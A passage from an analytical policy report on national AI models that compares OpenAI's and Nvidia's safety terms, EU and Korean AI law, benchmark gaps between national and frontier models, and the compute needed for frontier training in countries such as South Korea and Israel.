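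| Monitoring | Access by staff and partners; audit logs and misuse detection for some security work (stated) | Location and condition of chips (technical); nothing for models |
| Testing before deployment | Risk evaluation of every new model (stated) | Nvidia publishes its own test results; the licences require no tests from the buyer |
| Incident reporting | No commitment in the launch, security or localisation documents | No duty in the model licences |
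| Power to suspend | OpenAI can stop serving the model (technical) and end security partnerships (stated) | Nvidia can withhold new chips and support, and withdraw pretraining data on 30 days' notice (contractual); it cannot recall a downloaded model |

OpenAI's column lists more safety terms than Nvidia's, but most of them are only stated. Nvidia's strongest controls apply to hardware and serve US export policy rather than the safety of the models' users.

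Neither vendor's published terms include a duty to report incidents. If a localised ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice in Kazakh, or an adapted Nemotron leaked tax records, the terms would not require anyone to tell other governments running the same model. A government should put such a duty in its own contract with OpenAI or with the local company that operates its Nemotron system.

### What domestic law adds

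The European Union's AI Act fills some of these gaps. Since August 2025, developers that offer a general-purpose model in the EU have had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip most of the documentation but not the copyright policy or the summary.

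The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers must test these models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. OpenAI's promises cover much the same subjects, except incident reporting, but in Europe these duties are legal obligations. Open models are not exempt from them.

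Most national models are trained with far less compute than the threshold for Europe's stricter duties. Sarvam 105B and the largest dense Sarashina2 model each used less than a tenth of that amount, so neither would face those duties on compute alone. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion parameters for each token and would reach the threshold after about 30 trillion tokens of training.

The Act leaves a bigger gap for adapted models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a team that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The first Japanese Swallow model added about 5% to the compute of Llama 2, so a European team that did the same would have no duties as the developer of a general-purpose model. The Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, bind public bodies whichever model they use. But the Act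 does not apply to systems used only for defence or national security, so it would not cover a European army's version of the Palantir system.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Operators must tell people when they are using generative AI and label its output. "High-impact" uses in fields such as health care, hiring and lending carry further duties, including risk management and human oversight. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and monitor safety incidents. The implementing decree sets the threshold for these duties at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European figure. A model with as many active parameters as Ultra would reach that threshold only after training on about 300 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use, so the models in the national contest are almost certainly exempt from these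 duties.

The penalties are light too. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $22,000, and the government promised to impose none for at least the first year. Renting GPUs for one contest team for six months costs over a thousand times the maximum fine, so the science ministry has far more leverage through its GPUs than through the Act.

### Enforceable norms or a model that nobody can withdraw

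Supporters of hosted access can point out that a vendor that runs the model can detect and stop abuse. If a security agency used a chatbot on OpenAI's servers to infer citizens' political views from their messages, for example, misuse detection might flag the pattern, and OpenAI could close the account that day. If the agency used downloaded weights instead, only someone inside the government could object. This matters most in countries with weak courts and parliaments, where the vendor may be the only outside check.

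OpenAI's ability to suspend a government's access is a limited check on abuse. OpenAI accepts that it may be limited in what it can see in "highly sensitive environments", where abuse would do the most harm. It also has commercial reasons to hesitate before suspending a government that hosts a large share of its computing. A government that loses access can switch to an open-weight model, so it loses only the difference in quality between the two.

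The argument for open weights is that a hosted model exposes the buyer to decisions made abroad. OpenAI could raise its prices, retire a model that a health service depends on, or change its rules after a new government takes office in Washington. Mistral's finance chief made a similar point after foreign customers lost access to two Anthropic models. A ministry with its own copy of Nemotron avoids these risks for as long as its machines last. The ministry also keeps citizens' records off a foreign company's systems.

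The drawback of publishing a model is that nobody can recall it. If Ultra turned out to give real help with a biological weapon, Nvidia could take down the download page, but every existing copy would still work. A company that hosts its model can correct some mistakes later.

For routine public services in a country with working courts, open weights under domestic law seem the better choice, provided the government pays for the testing and auditing that the vendor no longer does. The case for hosting is stronger for models that could help with weapons or major cyberattacks, because a leaked copy could harm people far outside the buyer's country. Neither arrangement does much to protect citizens whose own government is likely to misuse the model. OpenAI could help them a little by publishing its contracts with governments and reporting each time it refuses or suspends one.

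## How far national models trail the frontier

A government that runs a national model instead of renting a frontier one usually gives up some capability, and in 2026 it gave up a lot. The newest French, Korean and Indian models scored well below the American leaders on independent tests, and below open-weight models that any country could download. They did better on narrower tests of speech and of local scripts and knowledge, though their developers often ran those tests themselves.

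### Three ways to measure the gap

The simplest measure is the difference between two models' scores on the same test. The Intelligence Index, which counted towards the scores in the Korean contest, combines nine tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index in October, it gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a score of 46. The gap had been 3 points on the previous version and widened to 12 because the tests changed. Most of the new index uses questions or answers that developers cannot see in advance.

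Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Mistral Small 4, a small French model, scored 27 in April 2026 and 4 on the version used in November.

Another measure is how long ago a frontier model reached the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a separate scale, the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis built to compare models over time. It relies on item response theory, a statistical method also used to grade school examinations. In the simplest version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty *b* with probability:

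$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one a unit stronger succeeds 73% of the time. Older and newer models share some tests, so the method can place them all on one scale even when no model has taken every test.

For a model with score *s* on day *d*, the lag is:

$$\text{lag} = d - t(s)$$

Here *t*(*s*) is the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model scored at least *s*. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model, and by 3 December it was 93 days, or about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, or about six months. A government that refuses Chinese weights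 therefore falls roughly another three months behind. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Three months is at the low end of the estimates. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and the length they could complete doubled every 5.5 months, which gives a lag of 5.5 × log₂ 1.74 months.

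The lag is longer in some fields and on some kinds of test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes unintentionally, so the private figure is probably closer to what a ministry would see with its own documents. Raschka also notes that AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

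National models can also be compared on how well they perform in the national language, which the Intelligence Index mostly doesn't measure. The index tests models in English, so a Korean model doesn't score higher for writing better Korean. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the company's multilingual test, Global-MMLU-Lite, outside the index.

### The national models' scores

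All the scores in this table come from Artificial Analysis, and only scores from the same version are comparable.

| Index version | Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, October–November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | American, closed | 58 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | American, closed | 57 |
| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Chinese, open weights | 46 |
| | GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Chinese, open weights | 32 |
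| | **Mistral Large 4** | French, open weights | 26 |
| 4.1, August 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Chinese, open weights | 53 |
| | Qwen 3.8 27B | Chinese, open weights | 52 |
| | **Motif 3** | Korean, eliminated from the contest | 47 |
| | **Solar Open 2** (Upstage) | Korean, still in the contest | 37 |
| | **A.X K2** (SK Telecom) | Korean, still in the contest | 35 |
| | **K-EXAONE 2.0** (LG) | Korean, still in the contest | 31 |
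| 4.0, January–April 2026 | GPT-5.2 | American, closed | 51 |
| | gpt-oss-120B | American, open weights | 33 |
| | **Sarvam 105B** | Indian, open weights | 18 |
| | **Sarvam 30B** | Indian, open weights | 12 |

Mistral's Large 4 has about a trillion parameters and is clearly the strongest of the European national models. Mistral calls it the best open model built in the West (Nolan 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*), but that claim applied to October, before Amazon published Ergo's weights. Even then, independent tests were less favorable. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing 2026) reported a score of 38 on the older index, behind models from four Chinese companies, with its best result on a cybersecurity test. On version 5 of the index, it scores 26 (Artificial Analysis, *Mistral*), which puts it further behind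 Kimi than Kimi is behind the leader.

Downing's article ranked Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China, although Motif 3 had scored 47 in August. The ranking and the score can both be right because the index changed in between. The Korean news service Edaily reported that Artificial Analysis had placed South Korea third in the world in late August, behind the United States and China. By then Upstage had released another model, Solar Pro 4, which scored 42.

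The Korean results look weaker next to a free alternative. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows new models closely, noted in August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52. That is 5 points more than Motif 3 and 17 more than SK Telecom's model, which has 25 times as many parameters as Qwen. Motif 3 reached 90% of Qwen's score, so it would miss the contest's 95% target even if it were measured against this small Chinese model instead of the world's leaders. The three teams still in the contest reached between 60% and 71% of Qwen's score, based on the scores reported in 서 (2026), *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*.

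Korea's lag can be roughly estimated in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker, matches GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Motif 3 scored 6 points less than GLM-5.2 in August, so the frontier had passed Motif 3's level at least five months earlier. The lag must be longer for the teams still in the contest. The same tracker put the best open-weight model 3.4 months behind the frontier in mid-year.

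Sarvam's lag was longer. In April, Artificial Analysis scored its larger model 15 points below gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model of similar size that OpenAI had released six months before Sarvam presented its own. That put Sarvam more than six months behind the best open-weight models, which themselves trailed the closed frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* page lists no version 5 score for the model. The score would probably be close to zero, given what happened to Mistral Small 4, which beat Sarvam's model by 9 points in April.

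Sarvam 105B's one relative strength was on tasks that require a model to act as an agent. It scored 25 on these, ahead of GLM-4.5-Air at 21, although it trailed that model overall.

Japan and the Gulf are harder to place. Japan's Sarashina and PLaMo and the Saudi ALLaM do not seem to have recent scores on this index. In November, Artificial Analysis listed K2 Horizon 32B, apparently the latest in a line of Emirati models, among its new evaluations, but the announcement gave no score. The Japanese Nemotron's first place on the Nejumi leaderboard doesn't help much, because its size class excludes every frontier model.

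### Who wins in the local language

Local models have their best results in reading text and recognizing speech. Sarvam Vision, with only 3 billion parameters, reads scanned documents in 22 Indian languages. *India's Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders*, from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), says the model was reportedly more accurate at this than Google's Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT in early 2026. The claim is plausible, since few foreign developers collect old Odia land records or Tamil tax forms. But Google has since moved on to Gemini 4, so any lead may not last.

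Malaysia's ILMU outperforms global models on Malay-language tests, according to Lu and colleagues, though they give no scores. In New Zealand, a broadcaster has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Mozilla presents these as models that their users could never have rented. That is a stronger case for local development than narrowly outperforming ChatGPT.

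The evidence on culture is thinner. It is mainly SEA-LION's improvement on the South-east Asian safety tests, which covered one narrow task and did not include the newest frontier models.

General models tend to outscore national ones on questions that need both knowledge and reasoning, even in the local language. KMMLU, a 2024 test by Guijin Son and colleagues, has about 35,000 questions from original Korean exams. GPT-4 scored 60% and Naver's HyperCLOVA X 53%, although Naver's model was ahead on Korean history. On ArabicMMLU, which Fajri Koto and colleagues built the same year from school exams across the Arab world, GPT-4 scored 72.5%, ten points more than the Emirates' Jais. All of these models are now old, but the pattern still makes sense because a large general model learns a good deal of Korean or Arabic in training and reasons much better.

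The evidence above lacks independent tests of dialect and national law that include both national and frontier models from this year. A health ministry that wants to know whether ALLaM understands a patient from rural Najd better than Claude does would have to run the comparison itself.

### The case for adapting open weights

These scores support the argument for adapting an existing open model instead of training one from scratch. A country that downloads Qwen 3.8 27B and trains it further on Korean text starts with a model that already beats everything in the Korean contest on general ability. The weights take up about 54 gigabytes at the usual precision, so the model fits on a single H100. The money saved could go into Korean data, tests and staff.

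Nvidia's own models are also evidence against training from scratch. In April its open-weight Nemotron Cascade 2, with 30 billion parameters, scored 28, more than twice Sarvam 30B's score and 10 points above Sarvam 105B's. Sarvam 30B activates fewer parameters per token and so needs less compute to run, but that hardly explains the gap in scores.

Sarvam's earlier adaptation of Mistral Small scored only 8, and the model it trained from scratch scored 18. This is weak evidence for training from scratch, because the adaptation used an older and much smaller base. The comparison mostly shows that a team should choose its base model carefully and replace it often.

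The best reply comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which warns that a company that publishes its weights today may stop. A country could then be using a 2027 model in 2028 for work that must stay on its own machines. SemiAnalysis proposes pretraining a model on one's own GPUs. The risk of losing supply is real. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it, and China could also restrict its own companies' releases.

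However, training from scratch would be a slow way to protect a country against a ban. Weights it had already downloaded would keep working, and a national model nine months behind the best open weights would need about nine months of progress at the usual pace to overtake the last free release. Until then, the country would be better off using that release. It could keep a small pretraining team ready for a ban without putting its weaker model into every ministry.

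Developing skills is a better reason for the larger effort. A team that only adapts models never learns to choose an architecture, balance the mix of data across trillions of tokens or rescue a training run that goes wrong after three weeks. Few teams have these skills, but several Korean companies now do. Teams can maintain them by training smaller models, as France's LINAGORA did on a public supercomputer, so skills alone do not justify trying to match the frontier.

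Distrust of foreign weights is harder to answer, because nobody can inspect a model's billions of weights and rule out hidden behavior on certain names or topics. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the full account of the data that the official definition of open-source AI requires. Switzerland's national model is more open, with its weights, data and training code all published.

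A model trained from scratch is safer in this respect only if its developers know what data it was trained on. Many national teams train on text generated by foreign models, which can pass some of those models' behaviour to the new one. A fully documented domestic model may be worth the loss of capability for a defence ministry, but almost certainly not for a tourism office.

### When a weaker model is good enough

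A lower score matters only if the task needs the missing ability. Mozilla puts the dividing line at tasks that would take a person about eight hours, and says the best open and closed models can both do shorter ones. Most requests to a government help desk take far less time than that. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes the same trade-off in terms of cost. It says closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and the price of those tasks falls sharply once an open model can do them too.

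SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency, uses a language model to analyse 30,000 customer cases every quarter. Lu and colleagues report that this made processing 62.5 times faster. The agency uses a model it bought to answer from records in a private database, and much of the gain came from search and good records. The gain did not depend on a national model or, as far as Lu and colleagues describe it, on a frontier one.

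Professional work is less forgiving. Artificial Analysis also groups its results by field, and in late November the gap between the leader and the best open weights was substantial in each:

| Field | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 63 | 49 | 14 |
| Health care | 65 | 52 | 13 |
| Engineering | 73 | 51 | 22 |
| Finance and accounting | 65 | 53 | 12 |

A government using AI to review contracts or design bridges would probably notice these gaps, and most national models are much weaker than Kimi.

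Weaker models are also more likely to invent answers. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge, adding a point for each right answer, subtracting one for each wrong answer and ignoring refusals. Sarvam 105B scored −60, meaning it gave 60 more wrong answers than right ones per 100 questions, and Sarvam 30B scored −72. The questions are hard, and a model that can look up the relevant regulation needs less stored knowledge. But even a chatbot fluent in Hindi is a poor choice for telling people whether they qualify for a pension if it guesses instead of declining to answer.

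The weaker model is not always cheaper. Mistral Large 4 cost $2.06 per task on the index, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored more than twice as high for $1.27. A ministry would pay a different price to run Mistral on its own machines, which it may have to do for sensitive records. Mistral Small 4, at 4 cents a task, is a bargain for simple work.

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, try to put these considerations into one formula. They score a model's fitness for an institution as:

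$$F = w_C C + w_T T + w_A A + w_\Sigma \Sigma$$

The terms stand for capability, trust, affordability and compliance with local rules and language. Each is between 0 and 1, and the weights *w* add up to 1. They argue that beyond a certain size a larger model becomes less suitable, because it is harder to audit and costs more. This follows largely from their assumption that trust falls as models grow, and they leave measuring the weights to later work.

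The formula still helps separate the decision to run a model on domestic machines from the choice of which model to run. A bank or ministry that gives trust and compliance a high weight has good reason to prefer a model on domestic machines to a rented frontier one. If it then compares a national model with an adapted Qwen on the same machines, and rates them equally on trust, cost and compliance, the only difference left is *w*C times the difference in capability, so the adapted model scores higher whatever the weights are. To be the better choice, a national model has to handle the local language better or have more trustworthy origins.

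A ministry can check the first of these cheaply. It could give 500 real requests, including some in dialect and some that mix languages, to the national model, an adapted open-weight model and, where privacy law allows, a frontier model. Its own staff could then grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If around 80% of the answers are correct, a difference of less than about five points between two models could be chance. A larger difference would be better evidence of how the models would perform in the ministry's own service than any score on the index.

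## Whether national buildouts give many states frontier-scale training capacity

National models trail the leaders partly because their developers trained them with far less compute. Sarvam 105B took roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, while xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 700 times as much. The data centres Nvidia is now supplying are much larger than most of the clusters used to train today's national models. A country with 260,000 GPUs could in theory train a model several times the size of Grok 4, but hardly any government will be able to use its country's GPUs that way.

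### What a given number of GPUs can train

The compute available for a training run is:

$$C = N \times P \times u \times t$$

*N* is the number of GPUs and *P* is each GPU's peak speed in operations per second. The utilisation *u* is the share of that peak the run achieves, and *t* is the run's length in seconds.

A Blackwell B200 is commonly rated at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, less than half of what Nvidia appears to advertise. Nvidia lists 360 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic for a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs, or 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU. That figure is for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips weights that are zero, and developers rarely train large models that way. Without sparsity, the figure is 2.5 × 10¹⁵. The B200 in an ordinary server draws less power and is about 10% slower, so 2.25 × 10¹⁵ is right for that chip and slightly low for the GB200. Developers who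 train with 8-bit numbers can get up to twice the speed.

Utilisation of 40% is good but realistic. Meta reported 38 to 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on as many as 16,000 H100s. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one B200 at 40% does about 7 × 10²¹ operations. The rest is multiplication:

| GPUs | FLOP in 90 days | Relative to the EU's 10²⁵ threshold | Relative to Grok 4 | Relative to the estimated frontier, December 2026 |
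|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 7 times | 14% | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 35 times | 70% | 7% |
| 260,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 180 times | 3.6 times | 36% |

The Grok 4 column uses Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In mid-2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The last column is an extrapolation, because leading developers seldom publish the training compute of their newer models. Epoch found that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs would now use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though the true figure could easily be half or double that.

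The EU's training-compute threshold is a poor guide to who is near the frontier. It was close to the frontier when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, but about 1,430 B200s can now reach it in 90 days, and many regional cloud companies have that many or soon will.

A country with fewer GPUs could also train for longer. Frontier developers have done this, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But the benefit is limited. Extending a 90-day run by another 90 days would double a country's total compute, while frontier training compute would grow by half in that time at its usual pace.

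### Why the arithmetic is too generous

The formula assumes that one developer has every GPU for three months and uses them all on a single run. South Korea's 260,000 GPUs will belong to five buyers, and the largest, Naver, is due to get 60,000. A team in the government's contest has about 1,000 GPUs for six months. If those are B200s and are used for nothing else, they can perform 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3% of the compute used for Grok 4.

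National totals also combine GPUs at different stages of deployment. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) sorts Nvidia GPUs into deployed, installing and announced, and governments should make at least this distinction in their own figures. Even deployed GPUs may be split among several sites. Developers can spread one training run over distant data centres, but this is harder to manage and usually less efficient than using a single site.

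At any given time, most of a leading developer's machines are not doing a final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving customers. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments. Epoch's study of training and research spending finds the same pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch converted the compute of their published models into dollars and compared the result with the spending in their accounts.

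So a developer in OpenAI's position probably uses less than a quarter of its compute for final runs. If the Korean government's 50,000 GPUs were all B200s and one developer used them all, with the same share going to final runs, the final run would get at most 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about a sixth of Grok 4's total. A national team could skip many experiments by copying published methods, but it would then depend on what other developers publish, and the best of them publish little about their newest models.

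The leading developers also have far more computing power in total. Epoch estimated it from the developers' own statements about electricity use, financial filings, analysts' figures and its research on large data centres. The unit is the H100 equivalent, and a B200 counts as about 2.3 of these:

| Developer | H100 equivalents in December 2025 | 90% range | Same capacity in B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
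| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 770,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 700,000 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 520,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 440,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 270,000 |

If the Korean chips were all B200s, everything Nvidia has announced for South Korea would therefore roughly match the computing capacity the smallest of these five had a year ago. A cluster of 50,000 B200s roughly equals OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023, which Epoch estimates at 103,000 H100 equivalents. OpenAI's fleet grew about 17-fold over the next two years.

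The budgets differ just as much. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. South Korea's planned $3.5 billion frontier programme would cover about a month of that spending. Even with enough money, a government could not immediately hire people who have already trained a model at this scale, since most of them work for the companies in the table or their Chinese competitors.

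### Where the chips are

The newest data on AI compute by country come from customs records of shipments from Taiwan. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged there, so the records show where most of them go, and Epoch AI adds an estimate of the chips China makes itself. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. 蕃新聞 reported an American share of 78% for the first half of 2026.

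An older dataset, *GPU Clusters*, lists individual machines and gives a similar picture:

| Dataset | What it measures | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip imports, October 2026 | Computing power of chips received since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| GPU clusters, May 2025 | Performance of known clusters | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |

Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimate that the list in *GPU Clusters* covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Companies and countries also differ in how much they disclose. Smuggling makes the import data less reliable. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, so some chips that appear to be in Malaysia may be in China. Still, two quite different methods put the American share at about three-quarters,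 so that figure is probably close.

Large single sites matter most for frontier training, and few are in China, let alone in smaller countries. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch was tracking more than 60 giant AI data centres in July, including unfinished ones, and that three were in China. All the sites together would have the capacity of about 12 million H100s. The average site would have the capacity of just under 200,000 H100s, or nearly 90,000 B200s, which is more than twice as many chips as the United States licensed for either Humain or G42.

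Europe's position shows how hard it is to catch up. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* adds up the known data centres of at least 10 megawatts and projects that European AI capacity will reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts a year earlier. The forecast projects that European capacity will grow tenfold to almost 21 gigawatts in 2031, but that Europe's share of world compute will be about 5% in both 2026 and 2031, with a brief rise to 8% in 2028. France would have 37% of European capacity in 2031, or about 2% of the world's.

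### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A country that hosts AI chips does not necessarily control them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of their machines are abroad, so part of the 18% outside the United States and China is American-owned. The private sector's share of computing power in the cluster database rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and governments now own little of it.

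The users of AI hardware can differ from both its owners and its host countries. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the cluster database, warns that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because many can be used over the internet. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest was spread across many owners and uses.

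In a 2025 study of compute sovereignty, Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the Oxford Internet Institute asked which country a data centre is in, which country's company runs it and which country's company makes its chips. They found that leading cloud companies rent out AI chips at sites in just over 30 countries, and that American or Chinese companies run most of these sites. The study counts locations, so a country with a few hundred GPUs can be listed alongside one with a million. It also leaves out clusters that companies and research institutes keep for themselves.

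In the rest of the industry, too, the links a country has through its companies differ from those it has through its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country is linked to. Swiss companies are linked to nine, but only one is present on Swiss territory. Vietnam has one through its companies and four on its territory. The report notes that neither kind of link establishes government control.

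### Israel's buildout of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that four private cloud companies would install more than 200,000 Blackwell and Rubin GPUs in Israel, in phases through 2030. The buildout would "enable Israel to create intelligence locally", according to the press release. Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026) puts the buildout at 450 to 500 megawatts and $25 billion to $30 billion, and estimates that it will increase the number of AI GPUs in Israel about 20-fold.

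The companies' individual plans come from Globes and from 钛媒体's *英伟达携合作伙伴在以色列部署逾20万块GPU，建设本地AI基础设施*, a Chinese-language report:

| Company | Home country | Planned GPUs | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDS AI | Israel | 100,000 by 2029, including 30,240 Rubins in 2027 | Builds its own |
| Nebius | Netherlands | Tens of thousands | Leases from the Israeli developer Mega Or |
| Crusoe | United States | Tens of thousands of Rubins | Works with local developers |
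| Highrise AI | Canada | Not stated | Works with the Israeli company Kardan |

All of the GPUs will be in Israel, but only about half will be Israeli-owned, and the share used by Israeli customers could be much smaller. SDS already serves Google and Microsoft from its data centre in Modi'in, and Nebius's customers worldwide include Microsoft and Meta. The Israeli state is also a Nebius customer, through the Israel Innovation Authority, a public body.

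The Israeli government's strongest power over the project is its control of electricity. The regulator stopped issuing electricity licences to data-centre developers in July and had not resumed by the end of November. SDS has asked for grid connections at four sites, of 180 to 875 megawatts each, and Globes expects only one or two to be built. The state can therefore delay the data centres or prevent some from opening, but this gives it no right to train a model on their hardware.

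If all 200,000 GPUs were B200s working on one training run, they could do 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, almost three times Grok 4's training compute. The announced plans don't include combining them for a single run. The last of the GPUs will also arrive around 2030, when that much compute will be a small fraction of a frontier run unless growth in training compute slows dramatically.

### A few more frontier states or many capable users

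National buildouts may soon bring a few more states near the frontier. The best evidence is China, which has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, shared among many developers, yet produces open-weight models only a few months behind the best American ones. Developers can evidently come close with less hardware than their American rivals have.

China has a tenth of the world's compute, which is twice Europe's share and more than half of what all countries outside the United States and China have combined. It also has several experienced developers competing with one another. France and South Korea perhaps have the best chance of joining the United States and China, because both have capable teams and large private investment. The Emirates will have enough electricity and GPUs for frontier-scale training at one site, but OpenAI is the main tenant of the site's first gigawatt.

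Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. By pooling resources, several middle-sized countries could reach frontier scale sooner than any of them could alone. They would have to agree on where to put the computing cluster and who gets the model, and so far most have preferred to announce their own projects.

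Almost all the evidence supports the other reading, that many states will be able to run and adapt good models but few will be able to train the best ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 B200s could do the computation for Nvidia's 2024 Hindi model in about 20 minutes and for Sarvam 105B in less than a day. The announced national sites therefore have far more computing power than they need to adapt models or to train a mid-sized one from scratch.

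Countries with national buildouts should have enough compute to serve their populations. OpenAI had about a billion users in 2025 and used around half its compute to serve them, or nearly one H100 equivalent per thousand users. At that rate, 10,000 B200s could serve 26 million people. Agents that work for hours will need much more compute per user, but a few tens of thousands of GPUs could still run a country's public services.

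The models trained so far also fit this reading. In August 2026 Poleg, a writer on technology and economics, added up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch's database by country. The United States and China accounted for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. The database covers only notable models and misses some national ones, but those are too small to change the totals much. Spending on national data centres had been rising for two years by then, so if it were creating new frontier developers, at least one should have begun to appear.

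### How the answer changes with time

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from language models published since 2012, that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. This rate and the growth of frontier runs give a rough estimate of how far behind a national developer would be:

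$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln(F/C)}{\ln(g \times a)}$$

*F* is the compute of a frontier run and *C* is the country's own. The factor *g* is the yearly growth of frontier runs, about 5, and *a* is the yearly gain from better methods, about 2.8 if the compute needed halves every eight months. With *F* at 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the formula gives:

| B200s | Lag if all of them work on one 90-day run | Lag if a quarter of them do |
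|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 19 months | 26 months |
| 50,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| 260,000 | 5 months | 11 months |

These lags are shorter than the compute gaps suggest. A developer with a seventieth of the frontier's compute would be only about a year and a half behind if its staff, data and methods were equally good. That assumption is generous, and the estimate of algorithmic progress comes from models older than those used today. But the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only about three to six months on most estimates. A country would need a training run on the scale of all 260,000 Korean GPUs to match these models, which it could download instead.

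The lag grows if the country stops buying. At these rates, a developer that keeps the same GPUs falls about seven more months behind each year, because better methods help everyone while only its competitors add hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A government has to increase its purchases at that rate to keep its share of new capacity.

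The same country does get closer to any fixed level of ability. If training methods improve at the estimated rate, 10,000 B200s could train a model as good as Grok 4 in 90 days by about mid-2027. A government that wants economic or military superiority needs to keep up with the leaders, and few will manage it. But the ability a model needs to help with, say, a major cyberattack stays the same, so more states will be able to train one every year. Controls on the largest clusters would delay this by a few years at most.

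The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by Epoch's measure, which includes memory and the links between chips, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. This helps countries that mainly use and adapt models, since each new generation of hardware can serve more of their citizens.

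## How much control the buying countries gain

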